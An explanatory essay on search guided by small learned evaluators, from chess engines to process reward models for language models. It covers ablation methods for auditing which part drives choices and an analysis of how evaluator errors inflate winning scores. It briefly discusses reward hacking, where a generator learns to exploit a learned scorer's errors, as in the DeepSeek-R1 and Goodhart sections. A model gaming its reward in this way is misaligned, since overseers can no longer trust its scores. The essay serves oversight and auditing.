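# Small learned evaluators and large search: which part makes the judgments, and how to audit it

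## How a small scoring model steers a large search

Many AI systems make decisions by generating many options, scoring them with a trained model, and keeping the best. A chess engine does this when it examines millions of positions before a move, as does a language-model system that writes dozens of answers to a question and returns one. The scoring model may be far smaller than the rest of the system, but its scores largely determine which option is chosen. Anyone who oversees such a system therefore needs to know what the scores measure and how heavily the search relies on them.

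Every version of the design has four parts. The *generator* proposes options. The *evaluator*, a trained model, scores each option. The *selection rule* determines how the system uses the scores to make a choice. The *search budget* is the number of options the system generates and scores before it chooses.

One maths problem that was shown to human labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. Suppose a language model, the generator, writes 64 solutions (the search budget). Many reach the right answer, 14, but some wrongly expand 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 and get 7. A smaller reward model, the evaluator, scores each solution, and the system returns the one with the highest score (the selection rule). The designers want a correct solution,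 so a solution's *true quality* is its correctness, which the score only estimates.

### Best-of-n, beam search and tree search

*Best-of-n* generates n complete answers, scores them all, and keeps the top one. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) used it with n = 100.

Many evaluators score every step of a solution, so the designers have to choose how to combine those scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) use the score of the last step, which worked best of the rules they tried. The choice can change which solution wins. Suppose a ten-step solution scores 0.95 at every step and a three-step solution scores 0.90 at every step. The ten-step solution wins under last-step scoring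 but loses when the scores are multiplied, because its product is about 0.60 and the three-step solution's is about 0.73.

Snell and colleagues also add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and return the answer with the largest total. If five solutions ending in 14 score 0.6 each and one ending in 7 scores 0.95, this weighted rule returns 14, whereas plain best-of-n returns 7.

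*Beam search* brings the evaluator in before the solutions are finished. With a budget of 64 and a beam width of 4, the version that Snell and colleagues ran goes like this:

1. The generator writes 64 candidate first steps.
2. The evaluator scores each of them.
3. The search keeps the top 16 (64 divided by 4) and drops the rest.
4. The generator writes four different next steps for each of the 16, which makes 64 partial solutions again, and the loop returns to scoring.

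The loop stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds, and the weighted rule then picks a final answer.

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) spends its budget less evenly. The problem statement is the root of a tree, each child is a possible next step, and each node carries a value and a count of visits. *DeepSearch* (2025) sets up maths problems in this form. A textbook iteration has four stages:

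1. Start at the root and walk down, at each node taking the child with the best mix of high value and few visits.
2. At the end of that path, have the generator write new next steps.
3. Score a new partial solution with the evaluator.
4. Pass the score back up the path, updating the value and visit count of every node on it.

If each iteration scores one new partial solution, 64 iterations use up the budget, and branches that score well early get most of the later visits. There are many variants. *DeepSearch* replaces the walk from the root with a choice among all the nodes at the edge of the tree. Snell and colleagues' lookahead search removes the randomness. The generator extends each candidate by up to k steps and the evaluator scores the endpoint, which takes k + 1 times as much computation as beam search.

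Beam search and best-of-n are closely related. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a beam search over chunks of text that becomes best-of-n when the chunks are unlimited in length and the beam holds a single candidate.

For oversight, an important difference between these methods is whether the evaluator affects what the generator writes. In best-of-n it doesn't, so all 64 solutions exist in full and a person can read the 63 that were rejected. In beam search and MCTS, the scores determine which partial solutions the generator continues. If a good first step receives a low score, the solutions that would have followed from it may never be written, in which case no log will contain them.

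*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of scorer can affect accuracy. The experiment changed the scorer while keeping the generator and the beam search fixed. With a trained evaluator that scores reasoning steps, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points across three language models at a beam width of four. With perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 5.4 and 3.9 points for the other two.

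### What the score is a score of

An *outcome reward model* scores a finished answer. To train one, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on the training problems and sampled 100 solutions to each. They marked every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a separate model to predict the mark. These labels are easy to produce when the correct answers are known, but a solution whose errors happen to cancel gets the same label as a sound one.

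A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues had people label about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. They used labels only up to the first mistake. In the fraction problem, the line with 6x − 7 would get a negative label and the lines after it would get none.

A *value model* predicts how well an unfinished solution will turn out. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a PRM, which evaluates whether the current step is correct. A true but useless remark about the fraction should get a high PRM score without raising the value. The value may stay high after a slip that the generator usually repairs later, even though the slip should get a low PRM score. The forecast is arguably more relevant for choosing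 among partial solutions. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues this because ordinary reward models can fail to reflect where an incomplete path leads.

In practice the categories overlap, mostly because human step labels are expensive. A common substitute is the rollout. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step (eight in the work of Zhang and colleagues), and the label is either the share of completions that reach the right answer or whether any did. Zhang and colleagues point out that a PRM trained this way is in effect a value model. Snell and colleagues searched against a PRM of this type. Cobbe and colleagues had their outcome model make a prediction after every token, which makes it a value model too.

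The source of the training labels affects how well an evaluator works. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on finding the first wrong step in a solution, using a score that balances accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. A PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled samples scored 40.1. One trained on the same samples with labels from a large language model scored 46.5, and one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. An overseer should probably check where the labels came from before trusting a model because it is called a PRM.

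Where no answer key exists, as with essays or advice, the usual labels are human comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard model. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

and training looks for the scores r that make the recorded preferences most likely. Only differences enter the formula. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so a raw score of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and a cut-off chosen for one reward model does not carry over to another.

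Many of these evaluators are language models whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. Some newer evaluators keep the original layer and write their verdicts as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) includes a type that writes a rationale for each step before marking it correct or incorrect, which gives an auditor more to read but takes more compute per option.

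### Learned scores and exact checks

Everything above is a prediction and can be wrong, unlike an exact check. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every line follows by the rules, and the rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) draws the same contrast between a PRM, which is a learned verifier that a generator can game, and a programmatic check, which is "checked rather than predicted".

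Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, used the game of Nim to show that a machine with an exact evaluator can play perfectly by looking only one move ahead. In Nim, a short calculation on binary numbers determines whether any position is won or lost. Shannon thought a simple exact function for chess would probably never be found, so he proposed combining an approximate one with deeper look-ahead. On this view, a designer adds deep search because the evaluator is inexact.

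Most real systems use both exact checks and estimated scores. A chess search reaches some positions where the rules end the game and many more where the evaluator has to estimate. Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), tested for the end of the game separately and left it out of the score. An audit can start by listing which options get an exact check and which get only a score.

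An exact check is exact only about the property it tests. Test cases for a program catch only the bugs they trigger, and matching final answers accepts a wrong argument that happens to reach the right answer. Exact checks are also often unavailable where people most want them. For the fraction problem, a few lines of code could check the answer by substituting it back (14/35 = 2/5). Most questions that people ask a language model have no similar check, so the search has to rely on the learned score alone.

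### Why the evaluator is often small

The search calls the evaluator once per option, so the time each call takes is multiplied by the number of options searched. Chess is the extreme case. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* describes a version with about 10.5 million parameters in the input layer and only 17,500 in the three layers after it, which processes about 50 million positions a second. An ordinary move changes only two or three of the 41,024 entries in each of the network's two input lists, so the engine updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. The input leaves out whether a king may still castle. The design relies on a very deep search to make up for crude scores at the end of each line.

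AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, has 27.6 million parameters, counting both the part that suggests moves and the part that scores positions. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran it with 400 Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulations in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They note that chess engines tune their value networks for speed, so the scores are not necessarily the best a network could give.

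The word "small" fits language models less well. Process reward models (PRMs) for maths mostly have between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times the size of Stockfish's network, and Zhang and colleagues also released one with 72 billion. Much of their testing used a 7-billion-parameter generator, so a 7-billion-parameter PRM was no smaller than the model whose work it scored. Scoring a solution is still faster than writing one. In the setup of Lightman and colleagues, the PRM scores every step of a finished solution in a single pass, whereas a generator needs a pass for every token.

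The scoring model can be much smaller than the model it steers. Zhou and colleagues steered models of up to 8 billion parameters with a pair of 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models, one tuned and one untuned. They scored each text by how much more probable it was under the tuned model than under the untuned one.

Cobbe and colleagues found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suggested that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones, without checking the reasoning thoroughly. This was a guess based on performance rather than on observations of the model's internals. If they are right, a small evaluator can be useful even when its judgments are shallow.

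### From chess formulas to language-model verifiers

Shannon outlined the design in his 1950 paper on computer chess. He estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that a game has about 10^120 possible continuations, far too many to play out. His machine would look a few moves ahead, score the resulting positions and work backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself (the *minimax* rule). The evaluator was a formula with hand-set weights: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and mobility.

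Samuel had the program learn the weights and fixed by hand only the sign of the term for having more pieces than the opponent. He observed that with that sign reversed, the program plays give-away checkers, and learning only makes it better at giving pieces away. The search procedure is the same in both cases, so this is an early illustration of how much of such a system's aim can sit in its evaluator.

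AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, popularised neural networks as the evaluator inside Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and AlphaZero followed in 2017. The chess engine Stockfish used only a handcrafted evaluation formula until August 2020, when its developers added a small neural evaluator. According to their announcement, they had trained it on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so the network learned to approximate the output of a search.

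Cobbe and colleagues applied the design to language models in 2021, using grade-school maths problems. Their verifiers improved results about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size would have. With their 6-billion-parameter models, however, accuracy began to fall beyond 400 candidates per problem. Two years later, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem for competition maths. Their process reward model solved 78.2% of the test problems, more than either an outcome reward model or majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidates.

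### Where the design stands in 2026

Research on evaluator-guided search remains active. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses process reward models (PRMs) to choose among up to 256 answers per question, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) runs best-of-n and beam search on phones. *PROMISE* (2026) applies PRM-guided search to recommendation systems. Much of this work uses small generators, where search can make up for the model's size. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search roughly matches a 32-billion-parameter model on three maths datasets.

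The evaluator's contribution to such gains can be modest. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026), picking the answer that the evaluator scores highest out of 16 raises an 8-billion-parameter model's average on four image-based benchmarks from 51.8% to 56.5%. A majority vote, which needs no evaluator, reaches 54.3%.

The main alternative to search with a separate evaluator is a single long chain of reasoning, in which one model checks its own work and backtracks, with no separate evaluator at the time of use. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model to reason this way by reinforcement learning. For reasoning tasks, the reward came from rules, such as whether the final answer was correct or whether code passed its tests. During training, the single-answer accuracy of an early version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024,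 a maths competition.

The team had also tried PRMs and MCTS, and explained why neither worked. With PRMs, they found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels do not scale. They also argued that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, where the generator learns to produce whatever scores well. Retraining the PRM to counter this takes extra compute and complicates the pipeline.

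MCTS was difficult to apply to text, which has exponentially more possible continuations than chess. Capping the number of extensions per node could leave the search stuck in local optima. Every step of the search also depended on a value model that was hard to train, so the team could not reproduce the cycle of self-improvement that had worked for AlphaGo.

This account supports only limited conclusions, because most of DeepSeek-AI's complaints concern training. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) separates the use of PRMs to guide search at test time from their use to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-AI grants that PRMs are good at reranking finished answers and that MCTS with a pre-trained value model can help at inference. It also says explicitly that its failures do not prove the methods unworkable. Eight months later, *DeepSearch* used MCTS within reinforcement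 learning.

R1 itself still gains accuracy when a method outside the model selects among its answers. On AIME 2024, a majority vote raises its accuracy from 79.8% to 86.7%. A perfect evaluator choosing among 64 samples would reach 90.0%, because at least one sample is correct for that share of the problems.

DeepSeek-AI still used learned evaluators for helpfulness and harmlessness, where no rule can check the answer. The team trained reward models for these and used them in the final round of reinforcement learning. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. In a system built like this, the scoring model no longer runs when people use the product, but its errors may already have shaped the generator.

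## Finding out which part makes the decision

When such a system makes a bad choice, an overseer will want to know whether the generator, the evaluator or the search is at fault. This question becomes testable if we define a part's role in judgment as how much changing that part alone changes what the system chooses.

In the fraction problem with 64 candidate solutions, if a different evaluator makes the system return a solution ending in 7 instead of 14, the evaluator decided that case. If all 64 solutions end in 14, the generator settled the answer before any scoring. The evaluator still decides which solution the user reads, and some may be much clearer than others. So it helps to record, for every change, both how often the choice differs and how much the average true quality moves.

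The definition is relative, so a finding that the evaluator adds nine points depends on what replaced it, the search budget and the problems.

### Removal, swaps and a perfect judge

The tests need a set of problems with a reference judge, such as known answers, and a log of every candidate with its score. An overseer can then:

1. Run the full system and record its accuracy.
2. Take out the evaluator, by picking a candidate at random or by majority vote.
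3. Take out the search, by cutting the budget to one candidate.
4. Swap the evaluator for a better one and a worse one, then do the same with the generator and the selection rule.
5. Let a perfect judge choose among the same candidates.

In best-of-n, a random pick from 64 independent samples is right as often, on average, as a single sample, so the two give the same baseline. Majority vote is a stronger baseline because it benefits from the extra samples without a trained evaluator.

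A perfect judge succeeds whenever at least one candidate is correct, so its accuracy equals the coverage. If the full system's accuracy is a and the coverage is c, the system loses c − a at selection and 1 − c at generation. DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024 has 90.0% coverage and 86.7% accuracy by majority vote, so better selection could recover at most 3.3 percentage points. Recovering the other 10 would require a better generator or more samples.

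This split is less clear for beam search and MCTS, because it counts solutions that the evaluator cut off early as generation losses. Also measuring coverage for the same number of independent samples would help reveal such losses.

### Chess engines with and without search

Chess offers some of the clearest removal tests. Researchers usually report the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap d between two players predicts the stronger player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a win:

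expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 64%. A 200-point lead raises this to about 76%, and a 400-point lead to about 91%. The Elo formula is the preference formula for reward models on a different scale, and both depend only on the difference between two ratings or rewards.

Ratings also depend on who plays whom. The Stockfish developers warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, notes that Elo assumes transitivity, meaning that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should tend to beat C. This assumption fails in a game like rock-paper-scissors, so the ratings are uninformative there.

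Ruoss and colleagues rated three versions each of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method. Both engines have a generator, the policy network, which gives each legal move a probability, and an evaluator, the value network, which estimates the outcome. One version uses only the policy network, one uses only the value network, and one uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) with 400 simulations. Every pair of players in the tournament played 400 games.

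| Version | AlphaZero: Elo | AlphaZero: puzzles solved | Leela: Elo | Leela: puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Both, with 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% | 2858 | 99.6% |

Adding the full search to the value network raises AlphaZero's rating by 478 points and Leela's by 440. With gaps that large, the version with search should score over 90% against the version without it, so most of the skill appears to be in the search.

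Comparing different engines suggests the opposite. Without search, Leela's value network comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with search, and it solves slightly more puzzles. Replacing AlphaZero's value network with Leela's adds 426 points when neither uses search, nearly as much as 400 simulations add. Based on these numbers, I think neither the network nor the search can be singled out as the part that plays chess.

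A player that uses only the value network still searches a little. It tries every legal move, scores each resulting position and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe this as a search of depth one and say it takes about 20 evaluations per move, compared with one for a policy player. For their largest network, the extra search raised the rating only from 2347 to 2385.

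The 478-point gain also doesn't measure search alone, because the value-only player ignores the policy. Moving to the full engine therefore adds the policy's suggestions as well as deeper look-ahead. The gains over the policy network are 693 and 566 points, but they include the effect of adding the evaluator. A cleaner test would keep the 400 simulations and give every legal move the same prior probability.

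The two engines differ in more than their evaluators. Ruoss and colleagues warn that differences in training and inputs complicate comparisons between engines, and that some conclusions hold only within their own family of models, where they could keep other factors fixed.

### Search that remains after its removal

When search is switched off at play time, AlphaZero's network still uses what it learned from search during training. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that the policy learns to match the move probabilities that the search produces, and the value network learns from the results of games played with search.

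*When Search Teaches Style* (2025) proposes a way to separate the two effects for a module that nudges the search towards certain moves but never feeds into the network. The test covers all four combinations of having the module on or off during training and on or off during play. If a network trained with the module keeps the behaviour when the module is off, the network must have learned it from the search results and games it was trained on. If a network trained without the module shows the behaviour only when the module is on, the behaviour comes from the search during play. An ordinary removal test covers only some of these combinations.

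Two systems can play equally well with search even when one has a weaker learned policy. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) compares AlphaZero with a modified version called VISA-VIS on a game that ends in a draw under perfect play. Both play optimally with search, but without it, AlphaZero's play gets considerably worse, and VISA-VIS has a significantly stronger policy. The paper also identifies positions where AlphaZero's policy picks a winning move while its value network predicts a loss, so the generator and evaluator can disagree even when trained together.

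Jones measured how far training can substitute for search in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied the size of the search tree at play time from 1 to 512 nodes. On the 9×9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in play-time compute with no loss of strength, down to a tree of a single node.

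Two Hex programs of equal strength can thus rely on search to very different degrees. Training also used a 64-node search for each move, so the trade-off is partly between searching during training and searching during play. Jones tested only one game, with simple rules, and the rate of this trade-off may well differ elsewhere.

### A new evaluator in the same engine

Stockfish offers a more direct swap. In August 2020 the engine contained both its handcrafted formula and the new neural network, and a user could switch between them. The Stockfish developers played the two versions against each other under two sets of conditions:

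- With one processor thread and 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move, the network gained 92.8 Elo points over 60,000 games.
- With eight threads and twice the time, it gained 89.5 points over 40,000 games.

The margin of error was about two points in each case. A lead of 93 points corresponds to an average score of 63%.

Both versions had the same amount of time, but Stockfish typically searches about half as many positions per second with the network, according to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page from the project's wiki. The version with the network won despite its smaller search. A test at equal position counts would measure the quality of the scores regardless of how long they take to compute, which is probably what someone auditing the scores wants. Equal time is probably more useful for choosing which evaluator to deploy.

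The wiki now puts the handcrafted formula about 250 points below the network. The gap was 90 before, and at least some of the increase is because developers froze the formula while the networks kept improving. The rest of the engine also changed. The announcement of Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, credits its gain to both the network and associated tuning of the whole engine. Tuning the search around one evaluator tends to make the other look worse, so the 2020 matches are better evidence about the effect of the swap itself.

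Release figures are even harder to interpret. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17. It has a new network design, but the total doesn't show how much of the gain came from the network and how much from other changes.

### The same language model with a different scorer

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* compared perplexity with a process reward model (PRM), in a test for language models roughly like the Stockfish matches in chess. The three generators had 7 to 8 billion parameters and the PRM had 7 billion, and each generator computed perplexity on its own text. The test set had 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including maths, medicine and logic.

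At a beam width of 4, the generator writes four continuations for each of four partial solutions, and the scorer keeps the four it scores highest of the 16. At width 1, the scorer has nothing to choose between, so it has no influence. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the change from width 1 in brackets.

| Generator | Width 1 (two runs) | Width 4, perplexity | Width 4, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
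| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 and 71.7 | 71.4 (+0.1) | 75.1 (+3.4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 and 59.2 | 54.3 (−5.4) | 65.4 (+6.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 and 42.3 | 38.5 (−3.9) | 51.2 (+8.9) |

At width 1, the two runs should differ only by chance, and they differ by at most half a point. At width 4, changing only the scorer moves accuracy by 3.7 points for Qwen, 11.1 for Llama and 12.7 for Mistral.

Width 1 also shows how accurate the generator is without the scorer. If a scorer kept continuations at random, the final solutions would be ordinary samples from the generator, about as accurate as those at width 1. The drops in accuracy for Llama and Mistral therefore suggest that selecting by perplexity was worse than selecting at random.

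That last conclusion is shaky. The standard errors at width 4 are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so the drops could be noise. The PRM's gains are somewhat firmer, at around two standard errors each, and all three models improved. But Mistral's accuracy under the PRM was 50.8% at width 2, 47.9% at width 3 and 51.2% at width 4, which also suggests a fair amount of noise. The study stopped at width 4 because of the cost, and it includes a formula for how wide a search a given scorer can support.

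In a log from the perplexity runs, a path leading to the wrong answer on one biology question scored −3.0405, and a path leading to the correct answer scored −3.0496. The search kept the wrong path by a margin of 0.009. Across 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates were less than 0.1 apart in 44.3% of cases. By the definition above, the evaluator decided all of these cases, but a small change in the scores would often have reversed its choice.

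The generator matters more than the evaluator in this experiment. Qwen, Llama and Mistral rank in the same order in every column. Mistral with the PRM and the widest search reaches 51.2%, still below Llama with no search. The evaluator can only rank the steps the generator produces, and Mistral produced fewer correct ones.

### How the best search depends on the other parts

In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger set of swaps on competition maths, using generators with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and PRMs with 1.5 billion to 72 billion. They compared best-of-n, beam search and a variant that keeps candidates diverse by splitting the beam into independent subtrees, mostly with budgets of 4 to 256.

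No method was best in every case. With Skywork and Qwen PRMs, the step-by-step searches usually did better than best-of-n. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, best-of-n was usually better, and guiding an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with those PRMs did worse than a majority vote. Liu and colleagues attribute this to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. In best-of-n, such a PRM's errors affect only the choice among finished answers, but in beam search they can lead the solution in the wrong direction at every step.

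Small generators gained more from step-by-step search, while large ones did better with best-of-n. For generators under 7 billion parameters, best-of-n was better on easy problems and beam search was better on harder ones. A removal test on easy problems alone could therefore miss most of what the evaluator contributes.

Their results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, allow a comparison with majority voting:

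| Generator | Single answer | Majority vote | Best search with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

PRM-guided search scores 27.2 points higher than majority voting with the smallest of these generators and 4.6 points higher with the largest. The last column uses the strategy that worked best for each generator, so it shows what a well-matched combination can do and probably overstates what a typical one would achieve. The 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter generators end up within a point of each other after starting seven points apart. Either the search makes up for the weaker generator, or both generators are held back by problems that the PRM can't judge reliably. The perfect-judge test would help distinguish these explanations.

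Liu and colleagues measured coverage on AIME 2024, a harder set. Coverage rose a lot as the budget grew, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only moderately, so the selection step evidently missed many of the additional correct solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator, replacing a 7-billion-parameter PRM with a 72-billion one raised accuracy from 33.3% to 36.7%, which is one more problem out of AIME's 30. On MATH-500, the same change raised accuracy from 88.0% to 91.0%, or 15 more problems.

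The selection rule is worth swapping separately. With the 7-billion Skywork PRM, a majority vote over the final answers, which ignores the PRM's scores, got 86.8% on MATH-500. Scoring each solution by its weakest step and taking the top one did worse, at 83.0%. Adding up the last-step scores for each distinct answer and choosing the highest total got 87.0%. With the 7-billion Qwen PRM, every rule got between 87.4% and 87.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to cleaner training data, since a language model had removed wrong steps labelled as correct, making a high score more likely to be deserved.

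An audit that compares only the share of correct answers can also miss part of an evaluator's influence. With the same generator and budget, one RLHFlow PRM led to solutions using nearly twice as many tokens as the other. The two PRMs had been trained on solutions averaging 333 and 237 tokens, and Liu and colleagues suspect that this biased them toward different lengths. The risk of missing such a bias is one reason to log how often, and in what ways, the choices themselves change.

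### Why the contributions do not add up

Results like these usually can't show what percentage of the performance is due to the evaluator and what percentage to the search, because the effect of one part depends on the others.

AlphaGo is an example of a system whose parts depend on each other. It scored positions with both a value network and rollouts, which are quick simulated games played to the end. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a rating of about 2200 with the value network alone, about 2400 with rollouts alone and about 3000 with everything combined. Removing the rollouts therefore lowers the rating by about 800 points, and removing the value network lowers it by about 600. The sum of these losses, 1,400 points, does not measure what the pair contributes, because it does not correspond to any actual comparison.

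Stockfish shows the opposite problem. By 2023 its handcrafted formula scored only positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), a repost of the developers' notes, reports that deleting the formula lowered the engine's rating by about 2 Elo points in each of three tests of 100,000 games. The same formula had been the whole evaluator three years earlier, but it now added little because the network could evaluate the same positions.

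The measured benefit of search depends on the unit. Search adds a similar amount of Elo to both value networks, 478 points for AlphaZero's and 440 for Leela's. But it raises the share of puzzles solved by 13.6 percentage points for AlphaZero's network and only 3.7 for Leela's, which left few puzzles unsolved without search.

For an audit, a table of results for every pairing of generator and evaluator, at several budgets, is safer than a list of each part's share of the credit. If two parts can do the same job, such as two reward models that both screen for harmful answers, the table should include a run with both removed. If they are only removed one at a time, each may look unnecessary because the other is still doing the job.

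## Estimating how much search an evaluator can bear

A larger search is more likely to turn up a good option, but it is also more likely to turn up a bad option with a very high score. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how the evaluator's errors are distributed. Some probability theory gives a rough estimate of the balance before anyone runs a large search.

### Why the winning score is too high

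Suppose n options are equally good, and each score equals the true quality plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores are accurate on average, but the system returns the option with the highest score, which is the one with the highest noise value.

The chance that one option's noise exceeds a level t is very roughly e^(−t²/2σ²), so about n·e^(−t²/2σ²) of the n options exceed it. That number falls to one at

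t = σ√(2 log n),

where log is the natural logarithm. The winning score is therefore too high by about this amount. The approximation is a little large: it gives 2.35σ for 16 options and 3.72σ for 1,000, while the exact averages are 1.77σ and 3.24σ.

Real options differ in quality, so a winner is usually both better than average and lucky. Suppose true quality and noise both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). By symmetry, half of any score is then quality and half is noise, on average. The last column of the table shows the results when the noise is twice as large.

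| Options | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | True quality with twice the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.72 |

The gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality also rises in every row. Search improves quality less when the evaluator is noisier, but more search never lowers it. So an inflated winning score is not by itself evidence of over-optimization. For quality to fall, there must be another cause, such as occasional extreme errors, errors that favour one kind of option, or a pool that gets worse as the search goes on.

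### Errors that make more search harmful

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error on an otherwise ordinary option, whereas with Gaussian errors it usually comes from a good option that also had an error in its favor.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume the error is independent of true quality and consider only options whose scores exceed a threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of a random option. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold makes average quality grow without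 bound. Keeping the best of n options is much like accepting only the top 1/n of scores, so the same should hold when n is large.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations at realistic budgets of up to 512 options. With Gaussian errors, quality never declined. The simulations also used Student's t distributions, whose tails get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell in all 24 settings. With 30, quality was still rising at 512 options. Those errors are also technically heavy-tailed, so quality should decline at some larger budget. An evaluator that passes a test at 512 options could therefore still fail at 50,000.

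Light-tailed errors are only reassuring if they are also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true quality is standard normal. The evaluator scores options exactly if they are more than one standard deviation from the average, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but at very high scores, overrated mediocre options vastly outnumber excellent ones. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted options therefore falls back toward zero.

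The result can be even worse than choosing at random. Suppose half of a generator's answers are right, and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. A random right answer outscores a random wrong one about 80% of the time. With ten of each, the best right answer scores about 3.0 on average and the best wrong one about 2.3. With 10,000 of each, those averages are 5.4 and 5.8, and the highest-scoring answer is wrong more than half the time.

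*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) derives the general result that, with Gaussian scores, wrong answers can dominate despite a lower average if their scores vary enough. In *Whether or Where?*, errors of uneven size also made best-of-n perform worse than random selection. One of the failed evaluators had a ranking accuracy of 0.828, so good accuracy on ordinary options is weak evidence that an evaluator will remain reliable under heavy search.

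To test whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 responses from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring token sequences also found nothing extreme enough to matter. These results are mildly encouraging, but a sample of 16,000 contains little information about one-in-a-million errors, and Kwa and colleagues accept that they can't rule out heavy tails.

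They also had to explain why Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that true quality declined, if reward models have light tails. They think the most likely reason is that errors and quality are related, because outputs that exploit an error may also have features people dislike. If so, an overseer should probably worry more about systematic errors than about rare extreme scores.

### The largest useful pool

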